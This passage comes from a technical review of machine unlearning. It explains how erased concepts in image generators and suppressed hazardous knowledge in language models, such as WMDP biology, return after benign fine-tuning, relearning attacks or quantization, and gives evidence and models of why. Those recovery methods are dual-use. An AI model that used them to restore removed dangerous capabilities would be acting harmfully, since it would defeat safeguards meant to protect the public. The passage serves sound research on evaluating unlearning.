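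*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight image generator. In one experiment, the researchers erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then fine-tuned on about forty pictures of things such as roses, lobsters and trout. The figures below show how often an automatic classifier recognized the erased person or object when the prompt asked for it.

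| Erasure method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

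This effect is called concept resurgence. The largest reversal was with EraseDiff. It had removed cars, ships and birds almost perfectly, but training on a few dozen pictures of other things completely undid the erasure. Some of the high figures overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because the erasure had hardly worked to begin with. A model unlearned with SalUn still drew recognizable cars, ships and birds 83% of the time before any fine-tuning.

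The celebrity test is also less "unrelated" than Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest. The new pictures showed other famous people, and one of the training captions, "A portrait of" followed by a name, was also a test prompt. In language-model research, this would count as harmless data on the same topic. The object test is more convincing because a lobster has little in common with a car.

As with language models, the method matters a lot. UCE's results barely changed in either experiment, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of its weights and used the gentler LoRA for most of the other methods. UCE erases a concept by calculating a change to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words influence the picture, rather than by gradual training. A celebrity's name then leads to something generic, such as "a celebrity". The researchers conjecture that this direct remapping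 makes UCE robust. UCE also held up on the newer Stable Diffusion v2.1, where fine-tuning raised ESD's celebrity score from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE's from 0.2% to 0.4%. UCE did much worse on violent and hateful content, which isn't tied to particular words, and about 65% of its pictures were still unsafe straight after erasure.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for the weaker methods by comparing two versions of ESD, one that edits only cross-attention and one that edits the rest of the network. The second was about four times easier to reverse, and an erased golf ball came back after 50 fine-tuning images. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that the second version edited, so it can reverse the change directly. An erased artistic style took longer to return than the golf ball,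 perhaps because a style is spread over more of the network. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that erased concepts return even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, provide a cleaner test of unrelated data. They suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion with ESD and then fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures. When they used LoRA for both steps, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. With full training for both steps, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%, and with full training followed by LoRA, it didn't rise (9.2% to 8.9%). So with the same pictures and erasure method, the effect ranged from no increase to a fivefold one.

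In these runs, unsafe images became more common in the first few hundred steps, before the model had picked up the Pokémon style. Even light fine-tuning may therefore be unsafe, since stopping early could leave a model that produces more nudity but hasn't learned the cartoon style.

Kim and colleagues found a similar return in FLUX.1, a more recent image generator. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, 25% of its images contained artists' signatures, up from 3%, although none of the Pokémon pictures had any. FLUX.1's developer has not published how it trained the model to avoid such content, so this may not be unlearning in the strict sense.

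*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of harmless data: general photographs, captions in four languages other than English, artistic images and medical scans. It tested eleven safety methods and scored each as 1 / (1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning, so 0.5 means no change and a lower score means the model became more harmful. Four methods fell below 0.5 after training on general photographs, and seven did after training with Arabic captions. UCE and its extension RECE scored highest after training on the photographs, which agrees with the results of Suriyakumar and colleagues.

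The scores are better for ranking methods than for judging the size of the damage. If Alam and colleagues applied the formula as printed, with harmfulness on their scale from 0 to 100, the worst score on general photographs, 0.149, corresponds to a rise of less than two points. They also found that after fine-tuning, the images became more realistic for all eleven methods and matched their prompts as well as before or better, so a user judging by the pictures would have thought that every run had gone well.

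## Does the return show that the knowledge was suppressed and not erased?

Knowledge that returns after harmless training was almost certainly still in the weights, provided that the new data didn't contain it, the model couldn't have reasoned its way to it, and the gain isn't just a damaged model regaining its ability to answer. Researchers can check all three conditions at once by giving a reference model the same training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in several unlearned models, while the reference model's accuracy didn't change. The evidence is less direct for hazardous knowledge in language models. Even knowledge that doesn't return may still be in the weights.

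### The argument in steps

Suppose a model gets a virology question wrong after unlearning and gets it right after training on school mathematics. The argument that unlearning had only suppressed the answer goes like this:

1. The mathematics problems contain nothing that bears on the question.
2. The model now answers correctly because it has the fact, and not because it has regained some general skill, such as choosing one of four options.
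3. It could not have worked out the answer from other things it knows.
4. So the information was already in the unlearned weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the conclusion an exact meaning. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine training the same model twice, on texts that differ only in this date, and then unlearning the date in both copies. If the method has erased the information, nobody can tell from the weights which copy had read 1948. The two sets of weights may differ, because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the date. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the criterion is

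I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, I runs from 0 bits, when the weights reveal nothing about the date, to 1 bit, when they settle it.

The criterion also explains why harmless data make a good probe. Let D be the fine-tuning data and A the fine-tuning procedure. If D has no connection with the answer, a standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

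I(A(U(θ), D), Y) ≤ I(U(θ), Y)

Fine-tuning can make information easier to read out of the weights, but it can't add information that neither the weights nor the data contain. The unlearned weights therefore held at least as much information about the date as the fine-tuned model's answers contain. If the fine-tuned model picks the right year 90% of the time on two-choice questions with equally likely answers, the unlearned weights held at least 0.53 of the possible 1 bit per question.

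Deeb and Roger apply the criterion only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the exact date would not change that. The criterion is also very strict, since a trace that no attacker could extract would still violate it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing every trace, and that making information hard enough to reach could in principle be sufficient, but they doubt that anyone can reliably measure whether it is hard enough.

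### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Nobody can compute the mutual information between a date and eight billion weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from test scores. They unlearned collections of independent facts from Llama-3-8B, then retrained the model on four fifths of each collection and tested it on the rest, a design Xiao and colleagues later followed. The argument above requires only that the retraining facts give no information about the tested ones, so it applies here even though this isn't benign fine-tuning.

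Three of the collections cover things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU grouped into fields with little in common, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years. The model could not have learned these pairs from the web, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning.

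The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the pretrained facts, it was above 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained questions to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

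The recovery rate makes the attack look somewhat more successful than the recovered share does. A model that only guesses scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scores 80%. Each fifth of the data used for testing also had only 157 questions, and Deeb and Roger reported results from the best epoch and the best learning rate, which pushes the figures up a little. Neither effect comes close to explaining a recovery rate of 88%.

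The results for birthdays were different. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and wrong-answer training. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, as it did in a related experiment where it reached 98%, then a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model without the information would achieve. These two methods may therefore have come close to erasing the birthdays.

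Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to reverse. They had only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning and leave the question open. If they are right, tests that teach a model its facts shortly before unlearning, such as TOFU and MUSE, make unlearning methods look better than they would on hazardous biology, which models learn in pretraining. This doesn't always hold, though, since RMU failed on the birthdays too, and Wang and colleagues restored almost all the exact wording of the MUSE news articles by training on pronouns.

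### Leaks in the data

Checking whether the new data contain the answers can be harder than it sounds. In an earlier version of their paper, Deeb and Roger recovered the birthdays as well. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found they had overlooked a few names that appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after gradient ascent and wrong-answer training disappeared. The episode is more worrying because the repeated names had different dates, so it isn't obvious what the model gained from them.

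Leaks of the forgotten facts through the fine-tuning data are less of a worry after ten biology papers or school mathematics than after a long run on web pages, which could contain a few relevant facts. Wang and colleagues found that the original models gained no biology from the six tasks. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because those models already knew most of the forgotten material and had less room to improve. Deeb and Roger's check on the birthdays is better because they used a model that didn't know them. If the data had leaked anything, that model's score would have risen well above guessing.

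### Answers by inference

A model might also infer an answer from related knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues give this as one reason why relearning studies on language models are hard to interpret, since a correct answer from an unlearned model doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. On WMDP, part of the recovered score could come from ordinary virology knowledge that training on general biology papers restored and that helped the model rule out wrong options.

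Inference can't explain the return of the dates, however. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help with the year in which Juan Carlos became King of Spain, yet the Years collection came back with a recovery rate above 88%. The result on the filtered WMDP set also counts against inference. Deeb and Roger cut the set from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, removing most of the overlap that could let one answer help with another, and the model still recovered. Inference also can't explain why the exact wording of the BBC articles came back after pronoun training.

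### Repair of a damaged model

Unlearning often harms more than its target, and further training on almost anything may repair the harm. In that case the score on the forget test rises along with the model's other scores. In the most extreme example, from Doshi and Stickland, Zephyr's perplexity on web pages rose from 7.9 to 2.13 billion after LLMU was used to unlearn all of biology. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of only 32,000. The unlearned model gave the correct next token a probability of about one in two billion, on (geometric) average.

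That model answered 7.4% of the biology questions correctly before training on web pages and 64.7% after. A repaired model that knew no biology would score about 25% by guessing, so repair alone could account for about 18 of the 57 points gained. The other 40 points require knowledge of biology, and that knowledge came from the weights unless the web pages taught the model as much biology as it had lost.

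The accuracy on answered questions helps to separate a model that has lost access to particular facts from one that has stopped working.

| Model | Perplexity on web pages | WMDP biology, all questions | WMDP biology, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 7.9 | 66.3% | 66.5% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 30,300 | 18.5% | 68.9% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 8.5 | 14.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama, original | 13.6 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
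| Llama, LLMU | 25.7 | 3.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama, RMU | 16.5 | 10.8% | 29.6% |

After unlearning with LLMU, the Zephyr model answered only a little over a quarter of the questions, possibly the easier ones, but when it did answer, it was right as often as the original. It seems to have lost the ability to take the test rather than its knowledge of biology. If so, "repair" is a fair description of what training on the web pages did, and the unlearning never erased the biology from the weights.

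The RMU models had much less general damage to repair, and their accuracy on the questions they answered was close to chance, especially for Llama. The return of knowledge after RMU is therefore much harder to attribute to repair than its return after LLMU.

### Giving a reference model the same training

The decisive experiment is to fine-tune the unlearned model and a reference model, retrained without the forgotten material, on the same harmless data and compare their scores on that material. If any of these objections explains the return, the unlearned model should do no better than the reference model. If the new data leak answers, or general knowledge is enough to work them out, the reference model will get them too. If the fine-tuning merely repairs a damaged model, the repaired model should do no better than a reference model that was never damaged. Siddiqui and colleagues define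 unlearning as successful when the unlearned model does no better than the reference model after the same fine-tuning.

Training a reference model can take a lot of compute, so Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers, which they could retrain in about three hours. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and tried to make the classifier forget 500 pictures of airplanes. Most airplanes look alike, and a model will label a typical one correctly even if it has never seen it, so a correct label would not show whether the model had forgotten the picture. The researchers therefore picked atypical airplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The reference model labelled a little under half of these correctly.

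Several unlearning methods had brought accuracy on the 500 pictures down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model further on only the retain set, which included none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% for three of the methods: SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's; circuit breakers, which disturb internal activations much as RMU does; and random relabelling. The reference model's accuracy hardly changed after the same further training.

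Repair could at most have returned the unlearned models to the reference model's level. Reaching nearly 100% required information about those particular pictures, which only the original training had supplied. The result held when the atypical pictures came from all ten classes, in a larger network, and on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. On a set of higher-resolution photographs, SCRUB rose from 85.7% to 93.4% while the reference model fell from 67.5% to 63.5%, though SCRUB had not forgotten much to begin with.

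A standard privacy test, which uses a model's predictions to judge whether a picture was in the training data, would have missed this. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, so by that measure SCRUB had unlearned the pictures as well as retraining would have.

An important difference from a company fine-tuning a language model is that this model had already trained on the retain set. When Siddiqui and colleagues instead used test pictures that the model had never seen, less of the unlearned knowledge came back.

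### The same control in language models

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, come closest to running this experiment on text. They used TOFU's invented author biographies and two small Llama models, with one and three billion weights. Because the biographies are invented, they could train a reference model on all the authors except the ones to be forgotten. They then trained every model for one epoch on the remaining authors' biographies.

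The scores below measure extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word. A score of 0.4 means that the model must be given the first 60% of the answer before it completes the rest correctly. Each score is an average over runs in which the model was meant to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

| Model | 1 billion weights: before training | After | 3 billion weights: before training | After |
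|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.120 | 0.331 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.195 | 0.380 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.054 | 0.123 |

The reference model's score barely changed, and every unlearned model ended with a higher one. In the smaller model, RMU ended at more than six times the reference score. In the larger one, NPO and RMU ended only slightly above it, so the size of the return depends a good deal on the model and the method.

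In one of these runs, gradient ascent on 10% of the authors left the smaller model with a score of 0.000 on a combined measure of nine general abilities. One epoch of training on other authors' biographies repaired this damage completely, raising the score to 0.596, against 0.593 for the reference model. Extraction strength on the forgotten authors also rose, from 0.033 to 0.392. If the training had only repaired the damage, extraction strength would have ended near the reference model's 0.059.

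The experiment is still not enough to support the argument for hazardous knowledge. The forgotten facts had been taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove in two cases out of three. The harmless data were question-and-answer pairs about authors, in the same format as the forgotten ones. Chen and colleagues also tested RMU on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after training on retain data, but the only comparison there is with the original model, which scored 58.3%.

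The answer can differ between datasets. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning attack. Every unlearned generator recovered more than the retrained one on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### What a partial return leaves open

A return gives a lower bound on how much knowledge the unlearned model kept. If training on film reviews brings back 30% of the lost score and the reference model gains nothing, then the unlearned weights still held at least the knowledge behind that 30%. The knowledge behind the other 70% may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that this training didn't reach.

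A result from Siddiqui and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell suppression from erasure. One of their methods keeps training on the retain set while shrinking the weights, so that the model gradually loses what it no longer uses. After ten epochs, accuracy on the forgotten airplane pictures was still 94.5%, and further training raised it to 99.3%. After 100 epochs, accuracy was 41.8%, and further training raised it only to 66.1%. The reference model stayed below 50%, so some influence of the forgotten pictures had survived. The longer unlearning may have erased the rest or suppressed it more strongly.

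Training that includes the forgotten data can be more informative than more harmless training. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used another RMU model on the same TOFU task. One epoch on the remaining authors raised its extraction strength only from 0.035 to 0.039, which most people would take as successful unlearning. They then trained it for one epoch on the remaining and forgotten authors together, and its extraction strength rose to 0.461. The reference model reached only 0.068 after the same training, so the difference must come from what was already in the weights.

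The reference model is necessary because training on the forgotten text is itself a way to learn it. After ten epochs, the reference model had reached 0.365 through ordinary learning, while the RMU model had reached 0.999. Without the reference model, the RMU model's whole rise would have looked like recovered memory.

### When nothing returns

Some unlearned models don't regain the knowledge because unlearning has badly damaged their general abilities. Chen and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from Zephyr with NPO and got a WMDP score of 24.5%, but MMLU had also fallen, from 58.6% to 25.1%. Both scores were at the level of guessing and stayed there after training on retain data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports the same pattern in eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Under a relearning attack, the RMU and Adaptive RMU models regained 27 and 30 points, while models whose general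 behaviour had collapsed regained little, so ranking by resistance alone would put the collapsed models first.

Other models may resist relearning because their weights have become hard to train, whatever information they hold. *DETER* (2026) tests this with small language models pretrained from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One model had medical text filtered out of its pretraining data, and another was trained in a way that actively suppressed the learning of medicine. The second model needed more than twice as much medical text as the first to catch up with an unfiltered model, so slow learning is not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The MNIST generators in *UNO* may be another case, because they recovered less than a retrained model that had never seen the digits, and they cannot have known less about the digits than that model did.

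The training run may also be too weak to recover the knowledge. On TOFU, Chen and colleagues trained one RMU model on the same data with different optimizers, the algorithms that use errors to update the weights. With one optimizer, the model's extraction strength stayed at 0.035, which an evaluator who tried only that optimizer would have reported as perfect unlearning. With another, it reached 0.597.

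Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect hidden knowledge by hiding some on purpose. They taught Llama the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts were certainly still in the first half. They also made the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, so that unlearning would hide individual facts rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Their test therefore works in at least one difficult case. They add that it might fail if each fact were hidden in a different place, because recovering one would then not help recover the others.

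Matching the reference model's behaviour isn't enough to show erasure either. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a model trained until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a reference model that had never learned the unwanted material. When both were then trained on the forget set, the matched model learned the material much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to give the same outputs, had no such advantage. Since all three gave similar outputs, the matched model's advantage came from the weights it had kept from its original training.

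Another weakness of tests that only read a model's outputs is that a model can pass them and still have the knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) demonstrates this with invented facts in nine small open models. Yang and Yeung built a matching reference model for each, which had never learned the facts, and compared 820 unlearning attempts with these references. Attempts that looked adequate on the phrasings used in training still gave the forgotten facts a probability about 17 times as high as the reference did when the facts were paraphrased. Yang and Yeung also took a model that knew the facts and only lowered the scores of the forgotten answers at its output. This left the knowledge untouched, but the model passed the complete set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

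The best available evidence for erasure would be an unlearned model that relearns at the same pace as a reference model under several kinds of training. But when Yang and Yeung retrained their reference models more than once on identical data, random variation between runs changed the probabilities of individual facts, by a factor of about 2.5 or more in the worst tenth of cases. A comparison with a single reference model would therefore miss any trace of a fact weak enough to fall within that variation.

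## Why can unrelated training weaken the suppression?

The most likely reason is that whatever suppresses the knowledge also slightly disturbs the model on ordinary text. Training on ordinary text then reduces the disturbance, and the suppression weakens along with it. Researchers have developed this idea into several accounts, which focus on the words that trigger the suppression, the direction and size of the change that unlearning makes to the weights, or the side effects that training on one text has on another. Each account fits only some of the evidence.

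### A toy model

A small calculation shows how this could work. It is the author's own and comes from none of the papers. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a forgotten question the score

score = k − s·d

and answers only if the score is positive. Here k is the model's knowledge of the answer, s is the strength of a suppressor that unlearning has added, and d is the signal from a detector that responds to the forgotten subject. With k = 3, s = 4 and d = 1, the score is −1 and the model keeps quiet.

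If the detector also responds a little to ordinary text, with d = 0.2, the suppressor makes the model's predictions on that text worse, adding a loss of ½(0.2s)², which is 0.32 at the start. Fine-tuning on ordinary text lowers this loss by shrinking s. The gradient is 0.04s, so with a step size of 1 each step multiplies s by 0.96. After seven steps s is just above 3 and the score is still slightly negative. After eight, s is 2.89 and the score is +0.11. The knowledge k stays at 3 throughout, and the training text contains nothing about it.

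| Detector signal on the training text | s after each step | Steps until the answer returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | never |
| 0.05 | × 0.9975 | 115 |
| 0.1 | × 0.99 | 29 |
| 0.2 | × 0.96 | 8 |
| 0.4 | × 0.84 | 2 |

Halving the signal roughly quadruples the number of steps needed, so harmless datasets that look equally unrelated could differ a lot in how fast they undo unlearning. If k = 0, the score slowly rises towards zero but never becomes positive, however long the training lasts. The reference models in the image-classifier experiments behaved this way, gaining almost nothing from further training.

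The calculation assumes that training can change only s. A real model could also lower its loss by reducing the detector's signal on ordinary text while keeping it on the forgotten subject. At the start, the loss is 20 times more sensitive to the signal on ordinary text than to s (s²·d = 3.2 against s·d² = 0.16). If the model could adjust that signal freely, training would mostly make the detector more selective, and the suppression would survive. The published results suggest that real models often can't do this, perhaps because the same weights produce the signal on both kinds of text, so reducing it on one reduces it on the other.

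### Trigger words and suppressor neurons

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares unlearning to planting a backdoor. An attacker does this by poisoning a model's training data so that a trigger, such as an odd word, causes behaviour the attacker chose. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its words to the triggers, and the jump to a random point to the triggered behaviour. Unlike an attack, this is unintentional and gives the model no new malicious ability. The retain term works like a defence against the backdoor, because it trains the model to behave normally when there is no trigger.

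The paper tested the idea by replacing one of the wrong options in harmless MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the biology forget set.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| NPO, squared-error retain term | 56.2% | 43.2% |
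| NPO, KL retain term | 55.8% | 29.4% |

The two NPO models differ in how the retain term measures departures from the original model's predictions. The original model did slightly better on the altered questions, probably because a virus is an easy option to rule out in a question about law. The RMU model lost 9.5 points, and the second NPO model lost nearly half its accuracy. RMU's drop also grew with c, the number that sets how far RMU pushes forget-set text. This fits the toy model, where a larger s does more harm wherever the detector responds by mistake.

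In another experiment in the same paper, training unlearned models only on samples from the cybersecurity forget set also restored their biology scores, and training them on samples from the biology forget set restored their cybersecurity scores. Cybersecurity papers don't teach virology, so the training probably weakened something that hid both subjects. The samples came from the forget set, so this isn't benign fine-tuning, but the cybersecurity samples were unrelated to the biology questions. Łucki and colleagues have also recovered hazardous knowledge by removing particular directions from an unlearned model's activations, which cannot add knowledge of biology.

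*Erase or Hide?* (2025) looks for the suppressor in individual neurons using attribution, which estimates how much each neuron pushes the model towards or away from an answer. It finds that existing unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons" that push against the forgotten answer but leave the underlying knowledge in place. These neurons resemble s in the toy model. The paper also finds that the models recover the knowledge after retraining on benign data, and its remedy is to stop such negative influence from growing during unlearning.

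Different unlearning methods seem to place the suppressor in different layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning, layer by layer, in five languages. The activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop in similarity for Chinese, and diverged sharply only after that. The paper infers that the model still processes the forgotten material much as before, and that unlearning mainly changes how it turns the result into words. Similar activations make this plausible but don't show that the activations contain the facts themselves. RMU can act much earlier, and the backdoor experiments applied it at layer 7 of Zephyr's 32.

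The trigger account doesn't easily explain the effect of unrelated fine-tuning, which the backdoor paper didn't test. School mathematics contains hardly any words from virology papers, yet training on it undid RMU as thoroughly as any other task Wang and colleagues tried. The suppressor must therefore respond weakly to text without trigger words, or training must weaken it in some other way. Sensitivity to trigger words also poorly predicts how easily fine-tuning reverses a method. In the table, the virus name hurt the NPO models more than it hurt RMU, but in two other studies NPO models regained their knowledge more slowly than RMU models.

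Finally, a detector that interferes less with harmless questions is evidently not always harder to remove. The paper's remedy, adding noise during unlearning, made models less sensitive to trigger words, but they then relearned faster from forget-set samples. The paper suggests that the noise smooths the loss around the retained text and so makes the model easier to train, though the only support is an analogy with theoretical work on simpler models.

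### Later training that points backwards

Wang and colleagues look at the weights and leave aside what the model does with particular words. One can treat the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and a training run as a move from one point to another. The difference between the end point and the starting point is called a task vector. Three of them matter here:

unlearning vector = weights after unlearning − original weights

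fine-tuning vector = weights after fine-tuning the original model − original weights

later vector = weights after fine-tuning the unlearned model − weights after unlearning

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Wang and colleagues calculated it for Zephyr unlearned with NPO and for a version of NPO they had trained to withstand later fine-tuning.

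| Pair of vectors | NPO | Reinforced NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Later fine-tuning and unlearning | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Later fine-tuning and fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A cosine of −0.41 means that for every unit the later training moved the weights, it moved them 0.41 units directly opposite to the unlearning direction and about 0.91 units at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, so the backward movement is not due to chance, even allowing for the fact that training never moves weights at random. In the reinforced model, which stayed unlearned through the same six tasks, later training moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning direction.

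The cosine of −0.92 is harder to explain. It means that NPO had moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to ordinary fine-tuning, though unlearning biology has no obvious reason to be the reverse of, say, learning school mathematics. Wang and colleagues don't name the fine-tuning task when they discuss the cosines, but they count mathematics as unrelated because its vector is almost perpendicular to the one produced by training on the hazardous text. If the task was mathematics, geometry limits the cosine between the unlearning vector and the hazardous-text vector to about 0.39 in either direction. NPO would then have mostly reversed a general effect of ordinary training, and reversed the learning of biology only to a smaller degree. Different fine-tuning tasks may share such an effect, for example a general improvement in predicting fluent text, in which case almost any task would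 move an unlearned model part of the way back toward its original weights.

This would also explain why fine-tuning the original model on the same tasks taught it no biology. The original had no suppression to undo, so a move along the shared component would have improved its general predictions without changing its biology score.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) runs the same test more precisely on much simpler networks that learn logical clauses, where researchers can find the weights that encode each clause. Fine-tuning on other clauses brought back an erased one, and the paper considers two explanations. The erased clause might need only a small change to become recognizable again, so that even a random-like change would be enough. Or clauses might share features, so that training on one restores a feature that another also needs.

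To decide between them, the paper measured how much of the change during fine-tuning ran parallel to the erasure. The fraction was close to 1 in every fine-tuning scenario, so fine-tuning had mostly reversed the erasure, which favours shared features. In Wang and colleagues' language model, the part of the change that reversed the erasure was much smaller, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is for single neurons and clauses and the other is for all the weights.

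The angle alone doesn't determine how much forgetting a run has undone, because that also depends on how far the run moved the weights. With a cosine of −0.41, the later training would have to travel about 2.4 times the length of the unlearning vector to cancel it completely. The knowledge may return well before that. In the toy model, the answer came back after s had fallen by only a quarter. The cosines are for NPO. Later training undid far more of RMU's forgetting, so if this account is right, RMU's cosine should be more strongly negative, which would be easy to check.

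### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that unlearned models relearn so easily because they remain very close to the original. They compared two measures on their image classifiers. The first is the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the straight-line distance, √(sum of squared differences). The second is linear mode connectivity, which involves blending the two sets of weights in different proportions and testing the accuracy of each blend. If accuracy collapses for some blends, there is a barrier between the models. If it holds up throughout, the unlearned model lies in the same region of good solutions as the original.

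Both measures separated the weaker methods from the stronger ones. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling had barely changed the weights, and the pictures they were meant to remove came back almost completely. There was no barrier between the SCRUB model and the original. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set had changed them more, had a barrier, and resisted the return of the forgotten pictures somewhat better. There was also a barrier between the reference model and the original, although both had started from the same random weights.

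The two measures gave different predictions for connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and the unlearned model. Its barrier was larger than those of other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved them a long way. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance is the more reliable predictor.

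Those two methods are also better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers built them to increase the distance and the resistance rose as expected. One of them adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set. The classifier has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves it by roughly 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66 units. Adding the noise requires no knowledge of the forgotten pictures. However, general accuracy fell, and the methods that resisted best had the lowest scores on new pictures.

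But distance can't be the whole cause. In networks of this type, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next often moves the weights further from the original ones without changing any output, and nothing is forgotten. So distance probably matters only when the change in weights destroys something, as random noise does. Distance also can't explain why training on pictures the classifier had already seen brought back more than training on new ones. A pull towards the original weights could explain this, because the original training had fitted them to those pictures.

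It is less clear how well this applies to language models. Fine-tuning reversed the shorter RMU edit to Zephyr more completely than the NPO edit, which is consistent with it. Siddiqui and colleagues also cite the finding that quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, can restore unlearned knowledge in language models. If unlearning has changed a weight by less than the rounding step, the original and unlearned weights often round to the same number, which removes the edit without any training. Rounding restored nothing in their own image classifiers. They suggest that language models have so many weights that unlearning changes each one only very slightly. Since fine-tuning restored knowledge in the image classifiers and rounding did not, the two kinds of recovery are at least partly different effects.

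### Side effects between texts

Training a model on one text also changes its predictions on other texts, because all its predictions depend on the same weights. The kernel, K, is a table of these effects. Each entry measures how strongly a training step at one position in a text shifts the scores of the possible next tokens at a position in another text. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses the kernel to predict how fine-tuning changes a trained-in behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and sketches how the same analysis could explain benign relearning.

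They call S the probability that the model's reply belongs to an approved set. For unlearning, the approved replies are those that don't express the forgotten knowledge, so S is close to 1 after successful unlearning and falls when the knowledge returns. For a reply of one token, the result simplifies to

change in S ≈ η × S(1 − S) × (rebound + driving)

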